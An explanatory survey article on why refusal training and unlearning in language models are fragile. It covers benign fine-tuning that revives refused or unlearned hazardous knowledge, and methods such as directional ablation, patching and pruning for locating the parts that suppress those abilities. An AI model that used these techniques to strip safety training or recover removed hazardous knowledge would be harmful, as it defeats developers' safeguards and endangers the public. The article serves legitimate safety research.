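# Locating the components that suppress abilities in safety-trained and unlearned language models

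## How suppressed abilities come back after brief training

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text. Some of that knowledge is dangerous or private, so developers usually train the model further to suppress it. Safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, while unlearning aims to remove chosen knowledge and keep the rest. Both can look successful on standard tests, but a short further round of training, sometimes on harmless data, often brings back much of the suppressed ability.

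One explanation is that the first training left the ability mostly intact but added or tuned a small mechanism that keeps it out of the model's output, and that the brief later training (re-fine-tuning) disabled this mechanism. Such a mechanism, if it exists, is called a suppression component. It is a small, identifiable part of the model (a direction in its internal states, a few neurons or attention heads, or a set of weights). Revival is the return of the ability, whether through re-fine-tuning or a direct intervention on the model's internals.

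### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which break text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, each vector has 12,288 entries. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this process in terms of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. No layer overwrites the stream, but a layer's output may cancel what an earlier layer added.

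Each layer adds to the residual stream twice, first through its attention heads, which carry information between positions. At a given token, a head computes a weight for that token and each earlier one, multiplies the vectors at those positions by its own matrices, and adds the weighted sum of the results to the stream.

The second addition comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward block). The MLP multiplies the stream by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix on the way back. The numbers in the middle are the activations of its neurons. Each neuron u has an output vector of its own, w_u, and the block adds up these vectors, each scaled by the neuron's activation n_u:

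MLP(x) = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃ + …

A neuron with an activation of zero therefore adds nothing, and a researcher can switch one off without touching its neighbours in the layer.

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities of the next token. Heads and neurons all contribute by addition, so each score is a sum of one term per component, although a rescaling step just before the final matrix complicates this slightly. It therefore makes sense to ask which part of a model produces a refusal. But these terms measure only direct effects, and a head in an early layer can have a large effect by changing the input to later layers even when its own term is close to zero.

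### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples. At each step, an optimiser takes a batch of prompts with the desired answers and shifts the weights slightly to make those answers more probable. Formally, it searches for a change Δθ to the weights θ that minimises the sum of −log p(answer | prompt; θ + Δθ) over the examples. One pass through the set is an epoch. With ten examples and a batch size of ten, an epoch is a single step, so brief training may take only a few steps.

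Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Many experiments on reviving suppressed abilities use a method that needs fewer computing resources, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). LoRA freezes an original weight matrix W₀ and trains a correction BA, so the model computes with W₀ + BA. B is tall and thin, A is short and wide, and the number of columns in B, called the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be. For a square matrix of side 12,288, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 2 trains about 49,000. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins.

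Reviving an ability with LoRA doesn't show that the change that suppressed it was small. LoRA makes a simple correction to each matrix it is attached to, but experimenters commonly attach it to matrices in every layer, and many simple corrections can add up to a change across the network.

### Refusal training and unlearning

Refusal training works on behaviour. As Huang, Hu and colleagues set out in their survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024), providers typically align a pretrained model either by supervised fine-tuning or by methods that learn from preferences between answers. Supervised fine-tuning is the procedure above, with harmful questions as the prompts and refusals as the answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common preference method, uses triples: a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. Write r(y) for the logarithm of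 the ratio between the probability of answer y under the model in training and its probability under a fixed reference model, normally a copy of the starting point. Up to a constant factor, DPO minimises

−log σ(β[r(chosen) − r(rejected)]),

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may stray from the reference. The loss falls as the refusal gains probability relative to the harmful answer. It depends only on the probabilities of outputs, so a model can drive it very low with everything it knew about the subject intact.

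Unlearning has the more ambitious goal of removing knowledge from the model. It uses a forget set, which holds text on the subject to remove, and usually a retain set, which holds text on what should stay. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the forget set, making that text less probable with each step. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) uses only the part of DPO that handles rejected responses. It pushes the model in the same direction as gradient ascent but destabilises it much more slowly. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which retrains a few of the lower layers so that hazardous text produces a fixed noise vector instead of the usual internal state, while other text produces the same state as before.

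Unlearning is usually judged against a model retrained from scratch without the forget set, which a perfectly unlearned model should match in behavior. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) consider this standard too weak for language models if it compares only outputs. Knowledge can remain in the weights without appearing in the output, and someone with access to the weights may be able to extract it.

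### Benchmarks for refusal and knowledge

To measure refusal, researchers give a model a fixed list of harmful requests and have a second language model judge the answers. The share of requests that get a harmful answer is called the attack success rate, or harmful compliance. Papers differ in which answers they count, and this affects the rates they report. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, used 330 requests from 11 prohibited categories, graded each answer from 1 to 5, and reported the share of 5s as the harmfulness rate. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, counted every answer that the judge labeled unsafe. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, sorted answers into refusal, deflection, compliance and incoherent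 text, so a lecture that gives no help does not count as compliance. Rates from before and after training can therefore be compared within one of these papers, but rates from different papers mostly can't.

The standard test for hazardous knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Li and colleagues built it from 3,668 four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover precursors to dangerous knowledge and closely related topics, because publishing questions on the dangerous knowledge itself could spread it. Random guessing scores 25%. A second multiple-choice test, MMLU, covers 57 subjects and is used as a proxy for general ability, to check whether a treatment damaged the rest of the model along with its target. On WMDP, experimenters count whichever of the letters A to D has the highest probability as the model's answer, even if the model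 would have refused in words, so that they can detect knowledge a refusal would hide.

This doesn't entirely work. Łucki and colleagues compared an open model with seven billion parameters, Zephyr-7B, with three treated versions of it:

| Version of Zephyr-7B | WMDP, biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4% | 58.1% |
| RMU | 29.9% | 57.1% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.1% |
| DPO, as refusal training | 27.9% | 49.7% |

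The DPO version, in the last row, was trained to answer questions on hazardous biology with one of 80 stock refusals, yet it scores as low as the two versions that went through unlearning. Some of the drop may be general damage to the model, since its MMLU score fell too, by eight points, but its biology score fell by more than 36. Li and colleagues treat a low WMDP score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse. On these figures, a model that has merely learned to refuse can also score near 25%.

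### The revival

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two models that had been through extensive safety training, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, for a single epoch on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. The harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2. Dolly, another benign collection, had a slightly milder effect, with final rates of 23.9% and 12.1%. The team used the officially recommended settings for Llama-2. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally increased harmfulness, but extra epochs did not necessarily do so.

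Nobody in this set-up was trying to remove a safeguard, which made the result uncomfortable for companies that sell fine-tuning as a service. The revival was partial, since Llama-2 still stayed below the worst grade on about five requests in six after training on Alpaca. Alpaca is also a large dataset, with tens of thousands of examples. The fastest case in the same paper used only ten examples, which did demonstrate harmful behaviour, and five gradient steps undid a large part of Llama-2's safety training. Qi and colleagues took this to suggest that current safety methods make "relatively surface-level changes to the model".

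Work from 2026 still finds that benign fine-tuning weakens refusal, and with less data. Guo and colleagues report attack success rates of up to 85.7% after only 100 benign examples, and Cao and colleagues found weaker refusal in 84 of 138 benign fine-tunes. Refusal largely held in the other 54, so the choice of model and data clearly matters. Huang and colleagues likewise found that one model's harmfulness hardly changed during training on SST2, a set of film-review sentences labelled by sentiment. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because they chose a low learning rate partly to keep harmfulness down.

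Knowledge comes back in much the same way. Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned their three treated models on ten examples from the retain set, which is designed to share nothing with the forget set, and recovered most of the lost WMDP accuracy. Li and colleagues had excluded fine-tuning after unlearning from the threats that RMU should withstand, reasoning that a company that keeps its weights private can always unlearn last, just before deploying the model. This is reasonable for such a company, but it doesn't protect a model whose weights anyone can download.

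*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) formally defines benign relearning as an unlearned model's recovery of a target part of its forget set after fine-tuning on a benign dataset that shares no items with that target. The dataset can still be related to the target. For example, a biology paper from outside the forget set meets the definition but may contain a good deal of relevant biology. Fine-tuning on encyclopaedia articles about random subjects is a stricter test.

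### Other causes of a fast return

Ten examples are too few to teach a model virology. When so little training restores a broad ability, most of what the ability depends on must have survived in the weights. That inference seems secure, but the argument is weaker for the further claim that something small was suppressing the ability.

The speed of recovery reflects how far a model's weights had to move, but it is weak evidence of how many had to change. Suppose unlearning had changed every weight in the network by a tiny amount. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights at once, so a few steps in the right direction could restore the ability even though no single component was suppressing it. Repairing such diffuse damage need not take longer than repairing damage in one place.

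A model can sometimes work out the missing facts from the new training data, so some apparent revival may not involve hidden knowledge. To control for this, researchers can give the same fine-tune to a model retrained without those facts. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) does this for knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities, and finds that the retrained model recovers too. Only recovery beyond the retrained model's is evidence that something from the first training remained in the model.

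Three explanations that don't involve a suppression component remain possible. The first training may have changed the weights so little that even a nearly random update can reverse the change. Alternatively, the new data may share internal representations with the lost knowledge and help rebuild it from what remained. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) raises both possibilities, and *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a mathematical account close to the second. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists a third, "elasticity", in which pretraining data so outweigh safety training data that further fine-tuning lets the model move back towards its pretrained state.

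## What it takes to locate a suppression component

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, gave an early version of the argument that training hides abilities behind something small. They distinguished three things that fine-tuning might do to an unwanted ability: delete it, amplify another ability that takes its place, or add a minimal transformation on top of it, which they called a wrapper. They spoke of revival both when they removed the wrapper directly and when they trained the model to forget it. Using one word for both makes it easy to assume that the two work in the same way, which needs evidence of its own. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

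1. The ability is still in the model after the first training.
2. A small, identifiable component suppresses it.
3. Disabling that component alone brings the ability back.
4. Re-fine-tuning brings the ability back by disabling the same component.
5. Protecting the component during re-fine-tuning prevents the revival.

### A weak claim and a strong claim

The weak claim, made up of premises 1 to 3, is that disabling the component is enough to revive the ability. The strong claim adds premise 4, that re-fine-tuning also revives the ability by disabling the component. Premise 5 then follows only if training has no other way to bring the ability back. The weak claim is enough to show that a safeguard is fragile against someone who can edit the model's internals. A developer who wants to make a model safe to fine-tune by guarding one component also needs premise 5 to hold.

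The weak claim doesn't imply the strong one. Suppose a model answers correctly whenever a certain score is above zero, and the score is the sum of two terms, one from the weights that hold the ability and one from the suppression component.

| State of the model | Ability | Component | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | +5 | −8 | −3 |
| Component ablated | +5 | 0 | +5 |
| Re-fine-tuned, component weakened | +5 | −1 | +4 |
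| Re-fine-tuned, ability strengthened | +12 | −8 | +4 |

Ablation works here, so the weak claim is true whatever the result of re-fine-tuning. Re-fine-tuning may weaken the component, or it may leave the component unchanged and strengthen the ability until it outweighs the component. Both models score +4, and no test of their answers would distinguish them. If the component's old contribution of −8 were copied back into each, the model with the weakened component would fall to −3 and stop answering, while the other would stay at +4.

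### Probing, steering, ablation, patching and freezing

A probe is a linear classifier fitted to a model's activations, for example to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Probing doesn't change the model, so a successful probe shows that the activations carry the information but not whether the model uses it. If a probe can recover the right answers from an unlearned model's activations, that is evidence that some knowledge survived (premise 1), but it isn't evidence about what keeps that knowledge out of the output.

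Researchers can follow a component through re-fine-tuning (premise 4) by fitting a probe beforehand and applying it unchanged afterwards. Cao and colleagues froze their probes because a refitted one would show only that the information is present somewhere. They also froze a probe for whether a request was longer than most, a property unrelated to harm. Just before the answer begins, this probe's separation of long from short requests fell to 0.72 of its original size, even in models that still refused. Fine-tuning evidently disturbs many readings at that position, so a weaker reading of the suppression component means little without such a comparison.

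Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, h' = h + αr. Directional ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

h' = h − (r·h)r

Ablating a direction from an activation h means subtracting (r·h)r, where r is a unit vector along that direction and r·h measures how far h extends along it. With h = (2, 1) and r = (0.6, 0.8), r·h is 2 and the result is h' = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) steer at one layer but ablate at every layer and token position, so that no later layer can write the direction back. To ablate a neuron or head, researchers set its output to zero or to its average over a dataset. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) slightly prefer the average, since zero has no special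 meaning for an activation.

Ablation tests premise 3 directly. Steering tests it less directly, because a large enough intervention can change the output through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

Patching copies an internal state from one run into another. The two runs can use different prompts or, more usefully here, different versions of the model, so patching is a natural way to search for the suppression component (premise 2). *Representational Inertia* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) replaced a trained model's residual stream at one layer with the one its predecessor computes for the same prompt, then used the remaining trained layers to produce the answer.

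However, the predecessor may supply the missing ability itself. When Sharma and Trivedi patched the original Zephyr-7B into its RMU version, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions rose from 31% to 63%. They then repeated the patching, but gave the original model the same questions with the options in a different order. The patched model picked the letter that was right for the reordered question 61% of the time, and the letter that was right for the question it was given only 13% of the time. The answers were coming from the original model, so the recovery is not evidence that the RMU model still had the knowledge. Removing a direction computed from the RMU model alone raised accuracy from 31% to 49%, which is better evidence because nothing was patched in from another model.

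Freezing keeps chosen weights fixed during training while the rest of the model learns. (In a frozen probe, by contrast, the classifier stays fixed and the model changes.) Freezing is one way to test premise 5, but if the ability returns anyway, this shows only that training can restore it without changing those weights. Training might still change them when they aren't frozen.

### Necessity and sufficiency

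A change to a component is sufficient for an effect if it produces the effect without any other change, and necessary if the effect can't occur without it. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with logic gates. If an output needs both A and B, breaking either one destroys it, but restoring only one in a model where both are broken does nothing. If the output needs only one of them, restoring either is enough, and breaking one does nothing because the other still produces the output. A researcher who only breaks components, or only restores them, can therefore miss some that matter.

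RMU behaves like the first kind of gate. It edits three consecutive layers, and Sharma and Trivedi restored the original version of each one separately. Accuracy rose from 30% to 63%, 62% and 47%, compared with 65% in the original model. In the opposite test, inserting any one edited layer into the original model left accuracy at 64% or more, and only inserting all three lowered it to 30%. Someone who had restored only the first layer might have concluded that it was the suppression component, although restoring the second has almost the same effect.

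An experiment that changes refusal by intervening at one place shows that the place can control refusal under the tested conditions, but not that it is the only mechanism or the one the model normally relies on. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues describe this as a gap between existence and uniqueness in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026). They reviewed 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. The caution applies to refusal in particular, since *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that several distinct directions control safety refusals about equally well.

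A behaviour can also pass through a component that training never changed. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the next position, and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Pasting the neuron's state from a working run into a broken one restores the answer even if the fault lies in the head, because that state already reflects the head's correct output. Similarly, every refusal might pass through one direction in the residual stream even though safety training changed only the earlier layers that recognise harmful requests. Ablating the direction would stop the refusals, but freezing the weights in the layer where a researcher found it would leave those earlier layers unprotected.

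Sharma and Trivedi make the same point about their own method. A successful patch at some layer may mean that training made its change at or before that layer, or that the later layers can't overcome the state they receive. To separate these possibilities, they also patched the other way, feeding the trained model's early states into its predecessor's later layers. Refusal in Qwen2.5-7B and in Tülu-3-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 with further training, switched at similar depths in both directions, as expected if the change is localized. Sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless) did not, and in two of the models the reverse patch never reached the trained model's rate.

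Research on stored facts also suggests that localization results can be a poor guide to which layer to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested 652 facts in the model GPT-J. For each layer, they measured how much restoring the MLP outputs around that layer recovered each fact, and how well editing the layer overwrote the fact. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the localization result raised this to 94.8%.

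Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) offer a possible reason in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. Methods that trace effects on the output tend to find the parts that extract a fact and pass it on, rather than the parts that look it up. Edits confined to the lookup layers held up better when the team retrained the model on half of the edited facts and tested it on the other half. Localization can evidently help if it finds the right stage of the computation.

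### Gap recovered

The size of a revival depends on how much the first training took away. Gap recovered expresses it as a share of that loss:

gap recovered = (after − suppressed) / (original − suppressed)

Suppose a model scored 64% on a test before unlearning, 30% after it, and 47% after a researcher ablated a component. The gap recovered is (47 − 30) / (64 − 30) = 17/34, or 50%. If re-fine-tuning the same unlearned model raised its score to 60%, the gap recovered would be 30/34, or 88%, much more than ablation recovered.

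The ratio becomes unreliable when suppression lowered the model's score by only a few points, because ordinary noise then makes up much of the denominator. For refusal, researchers also need to measure the original score. In one of Sharma and Trivedi's experiments, the Qwen2.5-7B base model refused 40% of harmful requests before any refusal training, so it would still refuse many of them after full recovery.

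Accuracy can also miss a partial effect, because removing a single component may not change any answers even if that component contributes a good deal to suppression. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend also measuring the difference between the scores of the right and wrong answers, which changes even when the chosen answer doesn't.

### Controls

A revival after an intervention supports the localization argument only with these controls:

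- Random directions of equal size. Any large enough disturbance might break a refusal. In Llama-2-7B, patching in the base model's state at layer 10 cut refusals from 97% to 28%, while random noise of the same size left them at 98%.
- Unchanged general ability. A score such as MMLU should stay where it was.
- Coherent text. The same patch in Llama-2-7B produced compliance in only 34% of cases, and another 38% of the answers were degenerate text. Replacing the state with its average removed every refusal and left nothing but gibberish.
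- Held-out prompts. Arditi and colleagues compute a candidate direction for each layer and for several token positions, and choose the one that works best. The best of many candidates will look good on the prompts used to choose it, so they test it on others.
- The same individual items. Ablation and re-fine-tuning should bring back the same questions if they act on the same component.

The last control tests the strong claim most directly. Suppose a model can no longer answer 100 questions after unlearning, and ablation and re-fine-tuning each restore 50. If the two effects were unrelated, about 25 questions would return under both by chance, whereas a shared mechanism should bring the overlap much closer to 50. Some questions are probably easier to restore by any method, so an overlap somewhat above 25 is only weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Matching totals don't show that the same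 questions returned. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) tested a measure of how accessible forgotten knowledge remains inside a model. The measure predicted fairly well how much a model would recover, but was close to chance at predicting which facts would return.

Random directions are too weak a control when researchers have optimised the intervention. A fair control is an equally optimised edit somewhere else in the model. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, used probes to pick 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B as the place where truthfulness is located. A simple edit worked clearly better at these heads than at random ones. But when they searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads, random sets often did as well as the chosen set, close to the result of fine-tuning the whole model. Five of 24 single heads drawn at random were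 also as effective.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows algebraically another way that learned directions can mislead. A direction can be the sum of two perpendicular directions. Activations on two prompts differ along the first, but no later layer reads it. Changing the activation along the second could change the output, but its value there is the same on both prompts. Patching along the combined direction uses the difference along the first to shift the activation along the second as well, which changes the output through a previously dormant pathway.

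*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) notes that other researchers dispute this reading of the experiments, but it gives a separate reason for caution. To a first approximation, the effects of the perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the other way. In a small model judging film reviews, a learned direction moved the answer three times as far as patching the entire state did. Across their experiments, most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the whole state's effect instead of rewarding larger effects. An unusually large effect therefore does not make a learned direction better evidence of a suppression component. The refusal direction is less exposed to this problem because it is a difference of means, although Arditi and colleagues chose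 among candidate directions partly by their effect on refusal.

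## Removable wrappers in small models

Nobody can write down the steps by which a large language model reaches an answer, so it is hard to check whether training left an ability untouched. Jain and colleagues worked mostly with small transformers on artificial tasks, where they knew the original computation before they tried to hide it. This let them define a wrapper precisely, and in some models they could remove one by deleting a single weight or a few neurons.

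### Capabilities and wrappers

Their definition splits each input into an identifier i, which specifies the task, and the data d to perform it on. A capability is a function f from data to answers. A model has it if, for every input with that identifier, a linear readout (one matrix multiplication) at some layer l gives the right answer:

readout_l(i, d) = f(d)

Since l can be any layer, a model may have a capability that never appears in its output. The definition also covers only a stated range of inputs. For example, an 8-bit adder can add, but only numbers that fit in 8 bits.

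Fine-tuning on a new task can reuse an old capability f by applying a further function g to its output. The capability is strongly relevant if g(f(d)) gives the right answer for every input d in the new task, and weakly relevant if it does so only on the fine-tuning examples, because of a regularity that doesn't hold in general. For a model that has to continue a film review in keeping with its opening, recognising sentiment is strongly relevant. Spotting words such as "not" is only weakly relevant, because they often appear in bad reviews but also in phrases like "definitely not bad".

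In the weakly relevant case, the team could often find specific neurons or layers in the later half of the model that seemed to carry out g, the wrapper. A wrapper is a broader idea than a suppression component, because it may turn the old result into a different answer instead of blocking it.

### A compiled counting model

Tracr is a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. Jain and colleagues used it to build a three-block model that counts the letter a in a string, then fine-tuned the model for 10,000 steps to count b instead. In some fine-tuning sets they rigged the strings so that the b's always outnumbered the a's by a fixed amount q. The model could then get every answer right by adding a constant to its old count:

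count of b = count of a + q

Here f counts the a's and g adds q. If q is 3, a rigged string with four a's has seven b's, so the shortcut gives the right answer. On an ordinary string with four a's and two b's, the model would still answer 7. The model's scores fit this account. After fine-tuning on rigged strings at a learning rate of 0.001 (which sets how far each step moves the weights), it counted b's correctly in 94.3% of rigged strings but only 2.2% of ordinary ones. Its output matched the number of a's in only 10.3% of ordinary strings, so it appeared on this behavioural test to have lost its original skill too, even though its attention still went to the a's.

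To find the wrapper, the team scored every weight w by w × ∂L/∂w, where L is the model's error on the old task, counting a's. Setting w to zero changes L by roughly −w × ∂L/∂w, so removing a high-scoring weight should improve performance on that task. Deleting one weight raised accuracy by over 60%. The pruned model still gave a range of answers, so its higher accuracy did not come from always giving one common number.

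The gain appeared only in models fine-tuned on rigged strings. The other models are a useful control, since a search that could always find a helpful deletion would presumably have found one in them too. Fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.1, which damaged the counting itself, also left no removable wrapper. The team tested this with what they called reverse fine-tuning, which is further training on data from the original task. It brought back the old count in a model fine-tuned at 0.01, even with a reverse learning rate of only 0.0001, but failed in the model fine-tuned at 0.1.

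Fine-tuning more easily damaged a second compiled model, which found the fifth-largest letter in a string by first sorting the letters. The sorting stayed intact only at the lowest learning rate the team tried, 0.0001. A learning rate that preserves one ability under a wrapper can therefore destroy another.

### Models trained on a grammar

A compiled model is much tidier than one that learned its task from data. Jain and colleagues therefore also trained transformers of about three million parameters on strings from a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules for generating text at random. Each prompt specified a task, such as counting, and a letter. In the version with a weakly relevant capability, 99.9% of the counting prompts in pretraining were for the letter a, and the rest were for b. They then fine-tuned the model to count b's in strings where b's always outnumbered a's by exactly one.

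After 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, the model counted b's perfectly in strings with this regularity and got none right in strings without it. Its accuracy on a's had fallen from 100% to 17.5%. At small learning rates, pruning 5 to 15 neurons (rows of a weight matrix) was enough to make these models count a's well again, and they became worse at counting b's. Linear probes could also read the number of a's from the layers of most fine-tuned models about as well as from the original. The probes did worse only when the learning rate was larger and the capability was weakly relevant.

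Whether pruning found a wrapper depended on both the learning rate and the data:

| Fine-tuning learning rate | Fine-tuning data that produced a removable wrapper |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | Only sets in which every string had the regularity |
| 0.00001 | Sets in which some or all strings had it |
| 0.000001 | All sets, including those without it |

One result resembles safety training more closely. Some models had seen plenty of b's in pretraining and so didn't need a shortcut, but fine-tuning at the largest learning rate on strings without the regularity still stopped them from counting a's. The team attributed this to an "inhibitor", a wrapper that only prevents the model from using the old capability. This is the closest case to a suppression component, but pruning neurons worked less well here and removed the inhibitor only partly. The inhibitor formed mainly in the models with the longest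 pretraining.

Reverse fine-tuning restored a strongly relevant capability in 100 to 1,000 steps and a weakly relevant one in about 3,000. For comparison, teaching a model to count a's when it had first learned to count b's took 4,500 steps and needed the larger learning rate, so having a weakly relevant capability saved only about a third of the steps. The models with weakly relevant capabilities recovered more slowly than those with strongly relevant ones, even though the team had demonstrated small wrappers most clearly in them, which is evidence against treating quick revival as a sign of a small removable part.

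The team also tried to remove a capability on purpose by training models to give the number of b's when asked for the number of a's. Reverse fine-tuning restored the right answers about as quickly as it did after ordinary fine-tuning, and probes could still detect the count of a's.

### Stories without twists

The most realistic of the 2023 experiments used language models with 91 million parameters that write short children's stories. The models were trained on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic stories labelled with features such as dialogue or a twist. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned them in three ways to stop writing twists. The simplest method left stories with twists out of the fine-tuning data. A harsher version also paired stories that had no twist with an instruction to include one, which trained the model to ignore that instruction.

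A classifier with 92% accuracy then judged how many stories had twists when the prompt asked for one. The control was a model that had never seen a twist in pretraining:

| Steps of training on stories with twists | Harsher fine-tuning | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The two started at the same level, so the difference at 30 steps is good evidence that something survived the fine-tuning. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up on this measure, although its prediction error on stories with twists never fell as low as the other's. Simple filtering was a weak treatment, since one model still wrote twists 44% of the time before any reverse fine-tuning.

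Probing also showed that the models' activations had lost little information about twists. The experiment shows that the ability survived and came back quickly, but the team didn't try to prune a wrapper out of these models, so they didn't locate what had suppressed it.

### The null-space account of safety fine-tuning

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) built an artificial task closer to refusal than counting the wrong letter, again using models of about three million parameters. Each input combined operations with a string of symbols to perform them on. Whether an input counted as unsafe depended on the combination, much as "design" is harmless or not depending on what follows it. Safety training taught the models to carry out safe instructions and to answer unsafe ones with a single empty token. The researchers compared supervised training,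 DPO and a form of unlearning that penalises the unwanted answer.

They then looked at how the weights had changed. Let W be the first matrix of an MLP before safety training, and W + ΔW the same matrix afterwards. W can produce outputs only in certain directions, and the directions at right angles to all of these form its left null space. For example, if W always produces vectors of the form (p, q, 0), its left null space is the third axis. If ΔW produces (0, 0, s), then when s is nonzero the output has a nonzero third coordinate, which W alone could not produce, and later layers can use that coordinate to treat the input differently.

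In the last two blocks of the trained models, the outputs of ΔW lay mostly in the left null space of W. Some of this follows from the shape of the matrix, which turns 192 numbers into 768. Its outputs span at most 192 of 768 dimensions, so even a random direction would have a projection of about √(576/768) = 0.87 onto the left null space. Better evidence comes from a comparison model trained further to follow instructions, whose weight changes lay much less in the left null space. The pattern also held for the second MLP matrix, which turns 768 numbers back into 192 and so leaves far less unused space.

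ΔW responded strongly to unsafe inputs and hardly at all to safe ones. As a result, the two kinds of input formed separate clusters in the later layers, and the unsafe cluster stretched along one direction. After DPO, the largest singular value of the unsafe cluster's covariance matrix made up 62% of the total, compared with 12% for safe inputs. This resembles the refusal direction in large chat models.

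The wrapper account also explains some failures of safety training. After DPO at the higher learning rate, a model gave the empty token on 99.6% of ordinary unsafe inputs, yet followed instructions with 97.2% accuracy on inputs that mixed safe and unsafe symbols. ΔW barely responded to the successful attacks, so the model processed them much like safe inputs.

To test the account by intervention, the team varied the size of the change:

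W(α) = W + αΔW

They increased α from 0 (the model before safety training) to 1 (the model after it), and then to 1.5. The clusters separated further as α rose. Going beyond 1 made the supervised models more resistant to disguised inputs with little loss on safe ones, but did not do the same for DPO or unlearning. This supports the claim that ΔW carries the safety behaviour. However, it is weak evidence of localization, because setting α to 0 undoes all of the safety training, which would remove the behaviour whether or not it was localized. Removing only the part of ΔW in the left null space would have been more informative.

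Jain and colleagues found similar clusters in Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, and a similar null-space pattern in Llama-2. Meta had not released a version of Llama-2 with instruction training alone, so the team compared the chat model with the pretrained one. That comparison can't separate the effects of safety training from those of learning to follow instructions.

### A suppressed feature behind one bias

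The smallest wrapper of all would be a single number. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied that case in an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The input has 16 features, each present 10% of the time, and the network squeezes them into four numbers h. Its output for one feature, B, is

output = max(0, u·h + b)

where u is a vector of weights and b is a bias. The team penalised this output until it was almost always zero, while keeping the encoder (the compressing half) fixed. Training had pushed u·h + b below zero, but u·h was still generally higher when B was present. Raising b therefore exposes the hidden signal.

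AUROC is the probability that an input with feature B gets a higher output than one without it, where 0.5 is guessing. In 100 models that stored B and another feature, A, in opposite directions, restoring b to its value from an earlier checkpoint raised AUROC from 0.505 to 0.815. At a threshold that gave 1.09% false positives, the models detected B in 35.5% of the inputs that contained it.

An intervention can make an inactive output active again without restoring the ability. In a control, replacing the clipped output with the absolute value of u·h + b also made the output larger, but AUROC fell to 0.159 because the output was now largest when A was present and B was absent.

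Further experiments, with 30 models each, show how much the result depends on the set-up:

| Set-up | AUROC before suppression | Suppressed | Bias restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder fixed, A and B opposite | 0.853 | 0.504 | 0.820 |
| Encoder learned, then fixed | 0.795 | 0.540 | 0.658 |
| Additional trainable layer | 0.787 | 0.509 | 0.538 |
| Smooth output function | 0.853 | 0.851 | 0.851 |

The intervention in the first row recovered 91% of the gap, but it closed only 69% of the gap in the error of reconstructing B when B was present, so the choice of measure matters even in a network this small. In the last row, suppression made the outputs tiny without changing their order, so there was no lost detection for the bias to restore.

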